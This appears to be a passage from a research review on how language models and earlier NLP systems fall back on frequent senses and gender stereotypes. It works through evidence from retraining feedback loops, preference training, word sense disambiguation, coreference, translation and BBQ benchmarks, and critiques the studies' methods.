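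The results of repeated training depended heavily on how well calibrated the model was at the start. In one experiment, half of the pictures showed dogs and the classifier was well calibrated from the start. After 90 rounds with 80% model labels, its share of dog predictions had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Taori and Hashimoto also used imSitu, choosing activities in which 60% to 80% of the people were women. Women made up about 70% of the labels on average, but 90% of the first model's predictions. After 16 rounds, their share of predictions was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the labels and 95% when it supplied half. Predictions for activities that leaned towards men became more male. Most of the distortion was therefore present in the first model, before any feedback, and having humans supply half the labels did little to limit it.

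The same contrast appeared in text. A small language model, GPT-2, completed sentences for 13 rounds, and its completions made up 80% of each round's new data. With a method close to sampling, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7. The share of toxic completions under beam search fell from 14.5% to 11.5%. Feedback can strengthen whatever is already common, which may explain the fall, since most of this text was harmless.

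Newer evidence on gender is less tidy. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, repeatedly trained a small language model on biographies that it had written itself. The model either completed the openings of real biographies or wrote new ones after seeing three examples. Its training in each round either continued from the previous round's model or restarted from an earlier one. The table gives an index of how differently the model recognised the professions of men and women in real biographies, where higher means a larger difference:

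| Training and writing method | Start | Highest | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, from real openings | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continued, from examples | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Restarted, from real openings | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Restarted, from examples | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

In one of the four cases the difference ended almost where it began, although Proskurina and colleagues describe a consistent increase. In that case, the model's accuracy at recognising professions had fallen from 80% to 72%, so it may simply have become worse for everyone. The researchers' other claim, that the bias grows before general ability collapses, fits the first round well. By the fifth round, scores on a broad knowledge test had dropped by 3 to 18 points in all four cases. The model wrote the biographies by sampling with a setting that slightly favours likely words, so the experiment does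 not show what pure sampling would have done.

### Language models as annotators

Feedback becomes more direct when a project uses a language model instead of a human annotator to label its data. In an unclear case, the model may choose the most probable reading even if its instructions do not tell it to.

Sivakumar and colleagues provide a test of this with sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun. In half of the sentences, grammar allows the pronoun to refer to either person, and in the other half only one. The models had to say whom the pronoun meant. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in how often a model chose an occupation when the pronoun was "he" instead of "she". The models had seen three worked examples first:

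| Model | Grammar allows either person | Grammar allows only one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 45.9 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.6 | 2.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 38.8 | 15.4 |
| Mistral 3 7B | 45.5 | 12.8 |

The models mostly followed grammar when it settled the question, but otherwise relied far more on which gender usually does the job. Llama 3 8B's choices leaned the same way as US employment figures. Further training to follow instructions reduced the bias somewhat but left its pattern nearly unchanged. These results are weak evidence of how a current model would do, because all four models are well behind the best ones of late 2026 and the largest was the least biased.

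Human annotators use stereotypes too, and the experiment did not compare them with models. But people guess differently from one another, which keeps some instances of the rarer reading in the data. A model that always gives its top answer makes the same guess every time, so asking it again adds nothing. Replacing annotators with a model also reduces m in Taori and Hashimoto's formula, which weakens the guarantee. Sivakumar and colleagues did not train another model on the answers, so their results cover only the initial guesses, not any later growth in the skew.

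Models that judge text add a bias of their own. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* cites evidence that language models prefer text written by language models to text written by people, and notes that this preference is unlikely to come from their training data. A developer who lets a model select training examples may therefore end up with more machine-written text.

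### Raters who prefer typical text

People can favour the common option even when no guideline mentions it. Chatbot developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train the model to produce highly rated ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters systematically prefer typical text, partly because familiar wording is easier to read and feels more likely to be true.

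They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with equal correctness ratings. As a measure of how typical each answer was, they used the probability that a pretrained language model gave to its words. The reward in their analysis has two main parts:

reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the answer)

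α would be zero if typicality made no difference. The estimates were 0.57 with one language model and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07. The raters had scored helpfulness, not typicality, so raters can favor common answers even when no written rule tells them to.

The result is strong evidence that typical answers get higher ratings, but the reason is less certain. Predictable wording may also be clearer, and clarity is a legitimate reason to call an answer helpful. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, so α may partly reflect real quality.

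Zhang and colleagues also derive what such a preference does in training. The usual method rewards highly rated answers and penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities, with a strength β. Among answers of equal quality, each one's new probability is proportional to its old probability raised to the power

γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a model originally continues a story about a doctor with "he" 60% of the time and "she" 40%, and both continuations are equally good. When γ is 1, nothing changes. The share of "he" rises to 69% when γ is 2 and to 88% when γ is 5. As γ grows further, the share approaches 100%, which is what the most-likely rule would produce. The calculation assumes that training reaches its theoretical optimum, so actual models may change less or in other ways.

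*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that more ratings would not solve the problem if raters share the preference. It also finds that ordinary fine-tuning on example answers does not inherently narrow a model's output. Depending on the model and the data, fine-tuning can make the output more or less varied, and it can bring the output closer to the right amount of variety whether it started with too little or too much. The narrowing that Zhang and colleagues describe comes specifically from training on preferences.

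A model can also retain proportions that don't show in its usual answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked for the name of a US state, they mostly got a few states, such as California and Texas. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states together with probabilities, the probabilities, averaged over ten attempts, closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of pretraining text.

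## Errors on less frequent word senses

A system that has learned which sense of a word is most common can do well on ordinary text by choosing that sense nearly every time, but its mistakes then fall mainly on the other senses. In *Addressing the MFS Bias in WSD Systems*, Postma, Izquierdo and colleagues (2016) looked at five word sense disambiguation (WSD) competitions held between 2001 and 2013, before language models became the standard approach. They showed that systems did far better when the right answer was a word's most frequent sense (MFS) than when it was any other.

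They looked closely at two of the best systems. IMS learns from sentences with sense labels. UKB does not train on labelled sentences, and instead looks for the sense with the closest links to the surrounding words in a network of word meanings. The test was 1,514 nouns from the 2013 competition, and for 60.6% of them the most frequent sense was correct. Recall in this table is the share of uses for which a system gave the right sense:

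| System | Most frequent sense correct | Another sense correct | All nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKB | 92.3% | 25.3% | 65.9% |
| UKB with correction | 85.4% | 36.3% | 66.1% |
| IMS | 86.4% | 20.9% | 60.6% |
| IMS with correction | 77.4% | 31.5% | 59.4% |

Without the correction, IMS scored 60.6% overall, the same as a program would score by always picking the most frequent sense. UKB has the same gap between common and less common senses, so training on skewed labels can't be the only cause.

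### Deciding when to reject the top sense

The correction is a second program that tries to predict when the most frequent sense is wrong:

1. The original system ranks a word's senses by confidence.
2. The second program, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), predicts whether the answer is the most frequent sense or one of the others. It uses the system's confidence and facts about the word, such as its part of speech, its number of senses and its usual subject area.
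3. If the prediction is "one of the others" and the system's first choice was the most frequent sense, the system's second choice replaces it. Otherwise nothing changes.

The correction raised recall on less frequent senses by about 11 percentage points for both systems but lowered it on the most frequent sense. Because the most frequent sense is correct for about 60% of the nouns, each point lost there cancels about one and a half points gained on the other senses. Overall, UKB's score rose slightly and IMS's fell slightly. A developer who cared only about the overall score would have had almost no reason to use the correction for UKB and a reason to reject it for IMS.

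Postma and colleagues also calculated that if UKB, the second program, always rejected the most frequent sense whenever that sense was wrong, its recall on the other senses would rise from 25% to 57%, and its overall recall from 66% to 78%. It would still get 43% of the less frequent senses wrong, because after rejecting the most frequent sense it would often pick the wrong one of the rest. The researchers attribute this kind of error to a lack of training examples for rarer senses, but that can hardly explain UKB's errors, since UKB doesn't learn from examples.

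### Language models and the hard cases

Language models can do the same task without special training, by choosing from a list of dictionary definitions in a prompt. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025) tested 16 of them on a corrected version of the standard English test set, which has 4,917 items. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 82.3 out of 100, and ConSeC, the best specialised system they tested, scored 83.0. The difference was not statistically significant. Always choosing the most frequent sense scored 65.2. On a sample of 400 items, a human expert scored 91.25 and GPT-4o scored 82.5.

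The systems differed much more on hardEN, a subset of 476 items chosen because specialised systems had failed on them. GPT-4o scored 45.6, ConSeC scored 7.4 and two other specialised systems scored zero. The near-zero scores therefore result from how the items were chosen. The same selection inflates ConSeC's score on the remaining items, where it beat GPT-4o by 88.5 to 85.0.

HardEN also tests more than rare senses, since an item can be hard because the right sense is rare, because two definitions are nearly the same, or because the gold label is wrong. Of GPT-4o's 70 errors in the sample of 400, a second expert judged only 25 serious and blamed most of the others on WordNet's fine distinctions. In one error, on a sentence about "five men and women" ringing church bells, GPT-4o chose the sense of "man" that covers any human being, which is probably less common than the correct one.

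WordNet lists a word's definitions in order of frequency, so people and models that favour the top of the list will often be right. When Meconi and colleagues shuffled the definitions, the models' average score fell from 76.5 to 74.7. GPT-4o, the strongest model, lost only one point. The smallest, with about a billion parameters, depended much more on position and dropped from 56.3 to 40.4.

### Examples in the prompt

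Developers often add worked examples to a prompt, and collections of examples usually contain more of the common senses. Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough (2025), in *Prompt Balance Matters*, tested whether this pushes models towards those senses. For each ambiguous word, they gave the model all the available examples, or cut every sense down to the number available for the rarest one, or used a limit halfway between. The noun "bank" had seven examples for the financial institution, four for the river bank and one each for two other senses. These are GPT-4o's scores on 300 sentences per language:

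| Examples of "bank" by sense | English | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (7, 4, 1, 1) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Halfway limit (4, 4, 1, 1) | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Equal numbers (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Sumanathilaka and colleagues conclude that unbalanced examples bias models towards frequent senses, but their results don't support this well. The most unbalanced prompts did best in Spanish and Italian, and the perfectly balanced ones did worst in every language except English, where they tied for last. Balancing also reduced the number of examples (from 13 to 4 for "bank"), which may explain the lower scores. To show a bias, one would have to keep the number of examples constant and count how often the wrong answer was a more frequent sense than the correct one. The experiment does show that discarding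 examples to balance a prompt usually does more harm than good.

### The newest models

GPT-4o is now an old model. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, tested 57 models and also had three professional lexicographers review 363 suspicious labels in the standard test set. The reviewers' decisions changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. The table scores the same answers against the original labels, against an earlier set of corrections from 2022 and against the new ones:

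| System | Original labels | 2022 labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| Always the most frequent sense | 58.9% | 61.3% | 61.6% |

These averages do not separate common from rare senses, but they put an upper limit on the error rate for rarer senses. The most frequent sense is correct for 61.6% of the items, so a less frequent sense is correct for the other 38.4%. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 4.4% of all items. Even if all of those errors were on items where a less frequent sense is correct, it would have got more than 88% of those items right.

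That figure may be too high, because reviewers saw an item only if most versions of GPT-5.5 disagreed with its label. The same calculation with the 2022 labels, which don't have this problem, gives at least 79%. Both figures are far above the 20% to 25% of systems from a decade earlier, although the test items are different. Philippov and colleagues listed the senses in order of frequency, but they also tried a random order and report that the ordering did not cause the high scores.

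The limit is much weaker for really rare senses. In the competitions that supplied part of this test set, a word's top three senses accounted for 90% of the answers in 2013 and 80% in 2015. If a tenth of the items have a sense ranked fourth or lower, and all of GPT-5.5's errors were among them, its overall score of 95.6% would mean that it got only 56% of those items right. The true figure is probably higher.

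### Translating the less common sense

Choosing from a list of senses is easier than using a word's meaning in some other task, because the list includes the rarer senses. A translation system gets no such list. *DIBIMT* (Martelli, Perrella and colleagues, 2024) tests translation into eight languages with 667 English sentences, each containing one ambiguous word. In "He poured a shot of whiskey", for example, "goccio" (a drop) is a good Italian translation of "shot" and "sparo" (a gunshot) is a bad one. Annotators compiled lists of good and bad translations, and a program checks which list a system's wording matches. The annotators also discarded any sentence that didn't make the word's meaning clear, so missing context can't explain a system's errors.

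The best of 22 systems, GPT-4, translated the word correctly 71% of the time. The commercial services DeepL and Google Translate were correct 66% and 57% of the time. These figures exclude translations that didn't match exactly one of the two lists, which were a quarter of GPT-4's. When annotators examined unmatched translations from some of the systems and extended the lists, average accuracy rose from 28.5% to 48.1%, because many of the unmatched translations were good. The remaining ones probably include more good translations, so the 71% is probably somewhat low. GPT-4's translations date from November 2023, and current models may do much better.

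Average accuracy was 34.5 points lower for senses ranked ninth or below in WordNet's order than for the most frequent sense. When a system chose a wrong sense, that sense was more frequent than the correct one 76% of the time, and it was the word's most frequent sense 51% of the time.

Some of this would happen by chance, since a rare sense has many more frequent ones above it. The test words have 10.6 senses on average, and the correct sense ranks 5.4th in frequency on average. A system that picked wrong senses at random would therefore choose a more frequent one roughly 46% of the time, and the most frequent one only about 10% of the time. The scoring also slightly exaggerates the effect, because it counts a bad translation that fits several senses as the most frequent of them, but this is unlikely to explain the rise from the 10% expected by chance to 51%.

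Martelli and colleagues also tested whether the systems produced better translations than the ones they ranked first. Nine translation models each generated up to 100 candidates per sentence. Taking the candidate that the model rated most probable gave an average accuracy of 36.7%, barely above the 35.8% from the simplest method, which picks the most likely next word at each step. Choosing the best candidate using the known answer would have given 50.8%. Some of 100 candidates will be right by chance, so this doesn't prove that the models had identified the word's sense. But in many cases the list included a correct translation, and the model gave a higher probability to one with the wrong sense.

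### How averages hide the problem

The standard test set contains words roughly as often as they occur in text, and the same is true of their senses. Most of its items therefore reward the most frequent sense. Martelli and colleagues made this visible by training a small classifier to read word senses from the internal representations of several models, and then testing it on both the standard set and their own sentences:

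| Source of the answer | Standard test set | DiBiMT sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random sense | 26.7% | 15.2% |
| Always the most frequent sense | 60.9% | 12.8% |
| OPUS (multilingual) | 68.3% | 12.5% |
| M2M100 (smaller version) | 76.2% | 30.0% |
| BERT-large | 79.5% | 46.7% |
| NLLB-200 (largest version) | 80.6% | 53.3% |

M2M100 trails NLLB-200 by about four points on the standard set, but by 23 points on DiBiMT, where most sentences use less common senses. The multilingual OPUS model beats the most-frequent-sense default on the standard set and is no better than it on DiBiMT. Rarity explains only part of the drop, because the words in DiBiMT also have more senses to choose from (10.6 on average, against 5.9), so even random guessing does worse there.

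Translation scores can hide the error even more thoroughly. The usual automatic measures compare a whole sentence with a reference translation, and a whiskey sentence with a gunshot in it may still match on every other word. One remedy is to give rarer senses more weight. DiBiMT includes such a score, which multiplies each item by the rank μ of its correct sense:

Σ μ × good(μ) ÷ Σ μ × (good(μ) + bad(μ))

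Here good(μ) and bad(μ) are the numbers of good and bad translations for senses of rank μ. A system that translates one first-ranked sense correctly and one ninth-ranked sense wrongly has an accuracy of 50% but a weighted score of 10%. GPT-4 falls from an accuracy of 71.1% to a weighted score of 64.4%, and Google Translate from 56.9% to 48.2%.

In *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, Navigli (2026) reviews this evidence and concludes that even very large models default to frequent meanings, and that the usual measures often mask this. He recommends reporting results separately for rare senses. He also cites a finding that GPT-4's accuracy fell from about 70% to 56% when an invented word replaced the ambiguous one and the definitions stayed the same. GPT-4 was evidently relying partly on what it had learned about the word, which could include how common each sense is, and not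 only on the sentence.

The recommendation is sound, but the diagnosis is partly out of date. Navigli relies heavily on two tests he co-wrote, one with Meconi and colleagues and one with Martelli and colleagues, in which the best-performing models were GPT-4o and GPT-4. The 2026 results suggest that any serious weakness in choosing among listed definitions is now limited to the rarest senses. Rerunning DiBiMT could show whether the newest models still mistranslate those senses.

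### When the test follows the same rule

Reporting rare senses separately does not help if annotators labelled the test data by choosing the most likely sense. In the earlier example of 1,000 uses of "pike", annotators labelled all 150 unclear ones as fish, although 30 of them meant the weapon. Suppose one system gets every clear use right and labels the rest as fish, while another reads the whole document around each sentence and always finds the true sense.

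| | Score on the test | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults to the fish when unclear | 100% | 97% |
| Always finds the true sense | 97% | 100% |

The test ranks the worse system first. A separate score for the weapon sense would not reveal the mistake, because only the 170 clear uses are labelled as weapons and the first system gets all of them right. That system would appear to find 100% of the weapon uses when it finds 85%. A third system that answered "unclear" for the 150 unclear uses would score 85% overall, although "unclear" is the most honest answer for them.

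The Parallel Meaning Bank is vulnerable to this problem because its rule for unclear words applies to the gold labels that researchers use to score parsers. Nobody seems to have measured how large the effect is there.

Philippov and colleagues provide evidence that errors in a test's labels can raise the scores of systems that make the same errors. SANDWiCH, a specialised system, had the highest score on the original labels, at 86.6%. Its score fell to 86.1% on the 2022 labels and 85.2% on the new ones, while the best language models gained about ten points. Some of the SANDWiCH answers originally marked correct matched labels that experts later rejected. The system may have learned these errors from training data that contained similar ones.

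Correcting the labels raised the score for always choosing the most frequent sense from 58.9% to 61.6%. The score should have fallen if the original annotators had often wrongly defaulted to the first sense, so this was not the main cause of their mistakes. In one case, a church stood among "fields" that the 2022 labels marked as open plains, the ninth sense on the list. The reviewers changed the label to the first sense, cleared land.

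But the review could easily have missed items wrongly labeled with the most frequent sense. Reviewers saw only items where the models disagreed with the label, so they would not have seen an item if the annotator and the models had all defaulted to that sense. They also removed items that they could not answer or agree on, and a default matters most in those items.

DiBiMT avoids the problem by using only sentences with a clear meaning. It can therefore show that systems override good cues in favour of a more frequent sense, but not what they do without cues. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to that question by testing "may" and "must". "Must", for example, expresses an obligation in "You must leave" and a conclusion in "You must be tired". Larger models distinguished the senses much better with additional context, and did worse on ambiguous uses without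 cues. Those trained on general text also preferred each word's dominant sense. This is consistent with models falling back on base rates when context provides few cues, though the evidence covers seven models and only two words.

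## Gender errors in translation, coreference and question answering

Systems can contradict a gender that the text specifies or guess one that it leaves open, and one sentence can lead to both errors. "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation" leaves the nurse's gender open, but "her" refers to the doctor, so the doctor is a woman. A Spanish translation normally needs a gender for each of them. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) gives an example with "el doctor", a male doctor, and "la enfermera", a female nurse. This translation gets the doctor's gender wrong and gives the nurse a gender that the English doesn't specify.

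Guessing is the only one of these errors that copies the most-likely rule directly. The rule applies where the text leaves a question open, so an annotator who followed it would still label this doctor a woman. Overriding means giving a cue too little weight against the base rate. Labels made under the rule might contribute to overriding by training a model to associate doctors with men so strongly that a pronoun no longer changes its answer. But a system could have learned to override cues in other ways, so its errors alone are not evidence about the rule.

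### Coreference: who is "him"?

To test whether systems rely on stereotypes when they link a pronoun to a person, researchers write sentences in which grammar or common sense determines who the pronoun refers to, and then change only the pronoun. Two groups published such tests in 2018, in papers that share the main title *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*.

Zhao and colleagues built WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. In "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped her", the pronoun refers to the housekeeper, and it still does if "him" replaces "her". Most carpenters are men and most housekeepers are women, so a system that relies on stereotypes will get the first version right but wrongly link "him" to the carpenter in the second. The three systems Zhao and colleagues tested scored an average of 21.1 points higher, out of 100, on the stereotyped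 versions than on the reversed ones.

Rudinger and colleagues built Winogender, a set of 720 sentences that each mention a person by occupation and one other person. In one, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late". Human readers matched the pronoun to the intended person 94.9% of the time. Replacing "she" with "he" changed the answer in 68% of cases for a system based on hand-written rules, 28% for a statistical one and 13% for a neural one. None of the three systems identified any manager as a woman, although well over a third of US managers were women.

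In *WinoPron*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) found that Winogender contains typing errors and sentences that break its own template, and that it tends to treat different forms of a pronoun as equivalent. All the models they tested had more trouble with object forms such as "him" than with other forms, so a difference in results between two occupations may partly reflect which form each sentence used.

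Language models still show the gap. Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, ran WinoBias on five models with publicly available weights. They also added mistakes typical of people learning English, such as misspellings and wrong prepositions, to see what happens when a sentence is harder to read. Real learner texts have errors in about 10–20% of their words. The table gives accuracy on the original sentences and at an error rate of 30%, the highest in the experiment:

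| Model | Stereotyped | Reversed | Stereotyped, with errors | Reversed, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0% | 59.8% | 84.9% | 50.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90.7% | 70.7% | 85.0% | 62.0% |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 94.7% | 78.7% | 90.1% | 67.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 95.3% | 83.9% | 91.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 96.7% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 78.7% |

A simple calculation helps to interpret these figures. Suppose that a model works out the answer from the sentence in a share s of cases, whichever pronoun the sentence contains, and otherwise picks the stereotyped person with probability q. Then

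stereotyped accuracy = s + (1 − s)q

reversed accuracy = s + (1 − s)(1 − q)

The two add up to 1 + s. For Llama they add up to 1.488, so s is 49% and q is 79%. For the largest Qwen model, s is 87% and q is 75%. By this estimate, the Qwen model has the smaller gap because it understands more of the sentences. When it doesn't understand one, it chooses the stereotypical reading nearly as often as Llama does.

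The added mistakes have a similar effect. They reduce s to 35% for Llama and 70% for the largest Qwen model, but q barely changes, staying between about 70% and 80% across all five models, with or without mistakes. Real models surely don't divide their cases this neatly, and the calculation assumes that changing the pronoun does not affect understanding. Still, the calculation suggests that many overrides are similar to guesses, in that the model fails to use the cue in the sentence and answers as if there were none.

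The models' explanations fit this account. Given a garbled version of the carpenter sentence, Mistral still linked "her" to the housekeeper every time. When the pronoun was "him", it chose the carpenter in eight of ten attempts, and one of its explanations was that housekeepers are typically female and carpenters male. Marcuzzi and colleagues found no such extra loss of accuracy on tasks in which no stereotype offers an alternative answer.

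Sivakumar and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning before answering reduced the WinoBias gap of Llama 3 8B, an older model, but the remaining errors followed the same occupational stereotypes.

The best models of late 2026 are far stronger than any in the table, and the trend with size suggests that their gaps are smaller. But a good score on WinoBias would be weak evidence of this because, as *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) warns, this well-known test may be in models' training data.

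### When the text has already given the pronoun

WinoBias requires a model to work out someone's gender from the structure of a sentence. A more direct test of overriding gives the person's pronoun in advance. In one example, the text refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she". The model must then fill the blank in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair", which only requires reusing "they".

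*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier results on this test. Models are most accurate with "he", followed by "she", "they" and the newer pronoun "xe". Adding one sentence about another person lowers their accuracy by 34%, while people make almost no errors.

Trinley and colleagues then looked for the cause inside language models from four families. They identified the directions in a model's internal activity that carry a piece of information, copied that activity from one text into another, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. This revealed three processes that compete to fill the blank:

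- retrieving the pronoun that the text gave for the technician
- repeating the most recent pronoun
- using the pronoun stereotypically associated with technicians

No single process explained the answers, but a mixture of all three accounted for 91% to 99.5% of them.

In the example, a wrong "he" probably comes from the stereotype and a wrong "she" from repetition. Both errors override the stated pronoun, but repetition has nothing to do with how common male technicians are. Counting every such error as a stereotyped default would therefore overstate how often models rely on base rates.

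### Translation: WinoMT

Stanovsky and colleagues built WinoMT, the first large test of how translation systems assign gender, by combining the sentences of WinoBias and Winogender, 3,888 in total. A program finds the word for the relevant person in each translation and identifies the word's gender from its form or article. The program's results matched native speakers' judgments 87% of the time, nearly as often as two native speakers agreed with each other (90%).

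The commercial systems of 2019 often got gender wrong. Google Translate gave the right gender for 64% of the sentences translated into French, 53% into Spanish and 40% into Italian. Microsoft Translator had the best result of any system in any of the eight languages, with 74% in German. Every system did better on stereotyped roles than on reversed ones, and nearly all did better on men than on women.

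One variation shows how little some of these systems relied on the pronoun. Stanovsky and colleagues put "pretty" before each woman's occupation and "handsome" before each man's. Google's accuracy rose from 53% to 64% in Spanish and from 38% to 49% in Russian. In Spanish, it translated "the pretty baker" as a woman, which it had not done when "she" was the only cue. The system could evidently produce the feminine form, but a stereotyped adjective affected its output more than the pronoun that determined the correct gender.

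WinoMT mainly measures overriding. It scores only the person the pronoun refers to, so in the sentence about the operation it scores the doctor but not the nurse. A system could translate every nurse of unknown gender as a woman without lowering its score.

### Translation: ConGA

In *ConGA*, Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) count both faults. ConGA (Contextual Gender Annotation) is a guideline for annotating English texts and their Italian translations. In the English text, annotators mark each word for a person as masculine, feminine or ambiguous. They choose "ambiguous" whenever nothing else in the sentence reveals the person's gender, as often happens with "I", "you" or "parent". But in a sentence about what women learn to think of themselves, they mark "we" as feminine.

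Names count as ambiguous too, unless they are the full name of a well-known public figure whose gender annotators can verify. Under this guideline, "Tom", which the Parallel Meaning Bank represents as male, would be ambiguous.

The Italian side has no "ambiguous" label. Annotators mark only words whose form shows gender, such as "reattive", the feminine plural of "reactive", and not words like "sensibili" (sensitive), which have the same form for men and women. They mark a masculine form as masculine even where Italian speakers might intend it neutrally. Numbers link all the words that refer to the same person or group, to show how each one was translated.

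Rescigno and colleagues applied the guideline to an existing dataset and to its translations by two models, TowerInstruct-7B and mBART. Of the 1,559 English labels, 909 were ambiguous, 356 masculine and 294 feminine. The table compares people and groups whom the annotator could match across the two languages:

| English → Italian | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous → masculine | 215 | 221 |
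| Ambiguous → feminine | 35 | 29 |
| Feminine → masculine | 8 | 25 |
| Masculine → feminine | 0 | 2 |
| Feminine → feminine | 104 | 88 |
| Masculine → masculine | 173 | 165 |

The first two rows show guesses, because each model assigned a gender to 250 people or groups whose gender the English text left open. TowerInstruct made 86% of them masculine, and mBART made 88% masculine. Of the English labels with a stated gender, 55% are masculine. At that rate, each model would have made about 137 masculine guesses, instead of 215 for TowerInstruct and 221 for mBART. This comparison is rough, since people whose gender the text doesn't give may differ from the rest.

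The middle two rows show overrides, which are much rarer but also lopsided. TowerInstruct turned 7% of the feminine references masculine and mBART turned 22%, while each turned at most 1% of the masculine references feminine. In a sentence about women who had to leave work once they married, both models correctly used the feminine "sposate" for "married" and then referred to the same women with the masculine "li".

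Rescigno and colleagues treat the imbalance towards masculine translations as the sign of bias, and point out that translating an ambiguous word as masculine is not an error in itself. Part of the imbalance comes from the Italian convention of using the masculine plural for mixed groups. For example, when "they" were "completely convinced" of a man's guilt, the translation "convinti" counted as a masculine guess, although most Italian translators would probably have written the same. In such cases, the models reproduce a written convention that works much like a default in an annotation guideline.

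Convention cannot explain every error. TowerInstruct translated "you're still dry, you're just being nice" with the feminine "asciutta" for "dry" and the masculine "bravo" for "nice", changing the listener's gender mid-sentence. The model apparently chose each form based on the adjective, regardless of who the listener was.

The guideline is more useful than the exact percentages. One linguist did all the annotation, so we don't know how often a second would have agreed about what is ambiguous. Both translation models are small by current standards, and Rescigno and colleagues ran TowerInstruct with a setting that strongly favours its most probable output, which can make a mild preference look like a firm one. The percentages of feminine labels that the models reproduced, 35% and 30%, understate their performance, because Italian often omits pronouns and each omitted pronoun counts as a feminine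 form that the model failed to reproduce.

### Questions whose right answer is "unknown"

A question-answering system can decline to guess, which Italian grammar often makes difficult for a translator. *BBQ* (2021), the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, tests whether systems decline when they lack the information to answer. It has 58,492 questions about gender, race, religion and other characteristics. In a typical gender question, the system is told that Sandra and David both work at the biology building and is asked who the scientist is. The right answer is "unknown". Other versions add the missing information, so the right answer is Sandra or David.

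The version without the information measures guessing. Suppose that a model answers N such questions, and that S of its answers follow the stereotype, C go against it and the rest are "unknown". The score combines how far the guesses lean towards the stereotype with how often the model guesses:

lean = (S − C) ÷ (S + C)

score = (1 − accuracy) × lean = (S − C) ÷ N

If a model answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 questions, follows the stereotype in 15 and goes against it in 5, the lean is 0.5 and the score is 0.1, or 10%. A model that applied the most-likely rule, with stereotypes as its base rates, would score 100%. But a model that never answered "unknown" and chose at random would score about zero despite getting every question wrong, so the score means little without the accuracy.

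For questions where the text supplies the answer, the score is just how far the answers other than "unknown" lean toward the stereotype. A model that reads the text correctly scores zero, because the right answer goes against the stereotype as often as it follows it. A positive score on these questions is a sign that the stereotype is overriding the text.

Developers still use the benchmark, and Anthropic's published safety evaluations include a section on it. AVID (2026), a public database of AI failures, lists an accuracy of 90.4% for gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. That figure covers nine social characteristics and does not separate guesses from overrides or show the direction of bias in the wrong answers.

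### How the answer format changes the result

The way a model has to answer can change its score more than the choice of model does. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 360 of BBQ's gender questions to three small models. Half of the questions lacked the information needed to answer. The models answered in several formats, including multiple choice with an "unknown" option and free text, which another language model then sorted into the same three categories. These are the results for the questions that should get "unknown", with the share of stereotyped guesses worked out from the published scores:

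| Model and format | Guessed | Guesses that followed the stereotype | BBQ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, multiple choice | 36.5% | 72% | +16.4% |
| Mistral 7B, free text | 2.5% | 78% | +1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 49.9% | 66% | +15.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free text | 19.2% | 71% | +7.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B, multiple choice | 21.0% | 76% | +10.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, free text | 33.7% | 64% | +9.2% |

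Mistral is the most biased of the three in multiple choice and the least biased in free text. Most of that change comes from how often it guesses, since its guesses follow the stereotype about three-quarters of the time in either format. This resembles the WinoBias results, where models differed much more in how often they fell back on the stereotype than in how strongly they favoured it when they did.

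The free-text scores may be slightly too low. Merzlyakova and colleagues checked samples of the sorted answers by hand and found that the sorting model occasionally recorded "unknown" too readily. They think this could account for some of the drop in measured bias.

The order of the answer options also affects the results. On questions about "the man" and "the woman", Mistral's score was 7.4% when "unknown" came first and 30.7% when the order was male, "unknown", female. Llama was also most accurate when "unknown" came first, but Gemma did best when it came last, so no single order would be fair to all three models.

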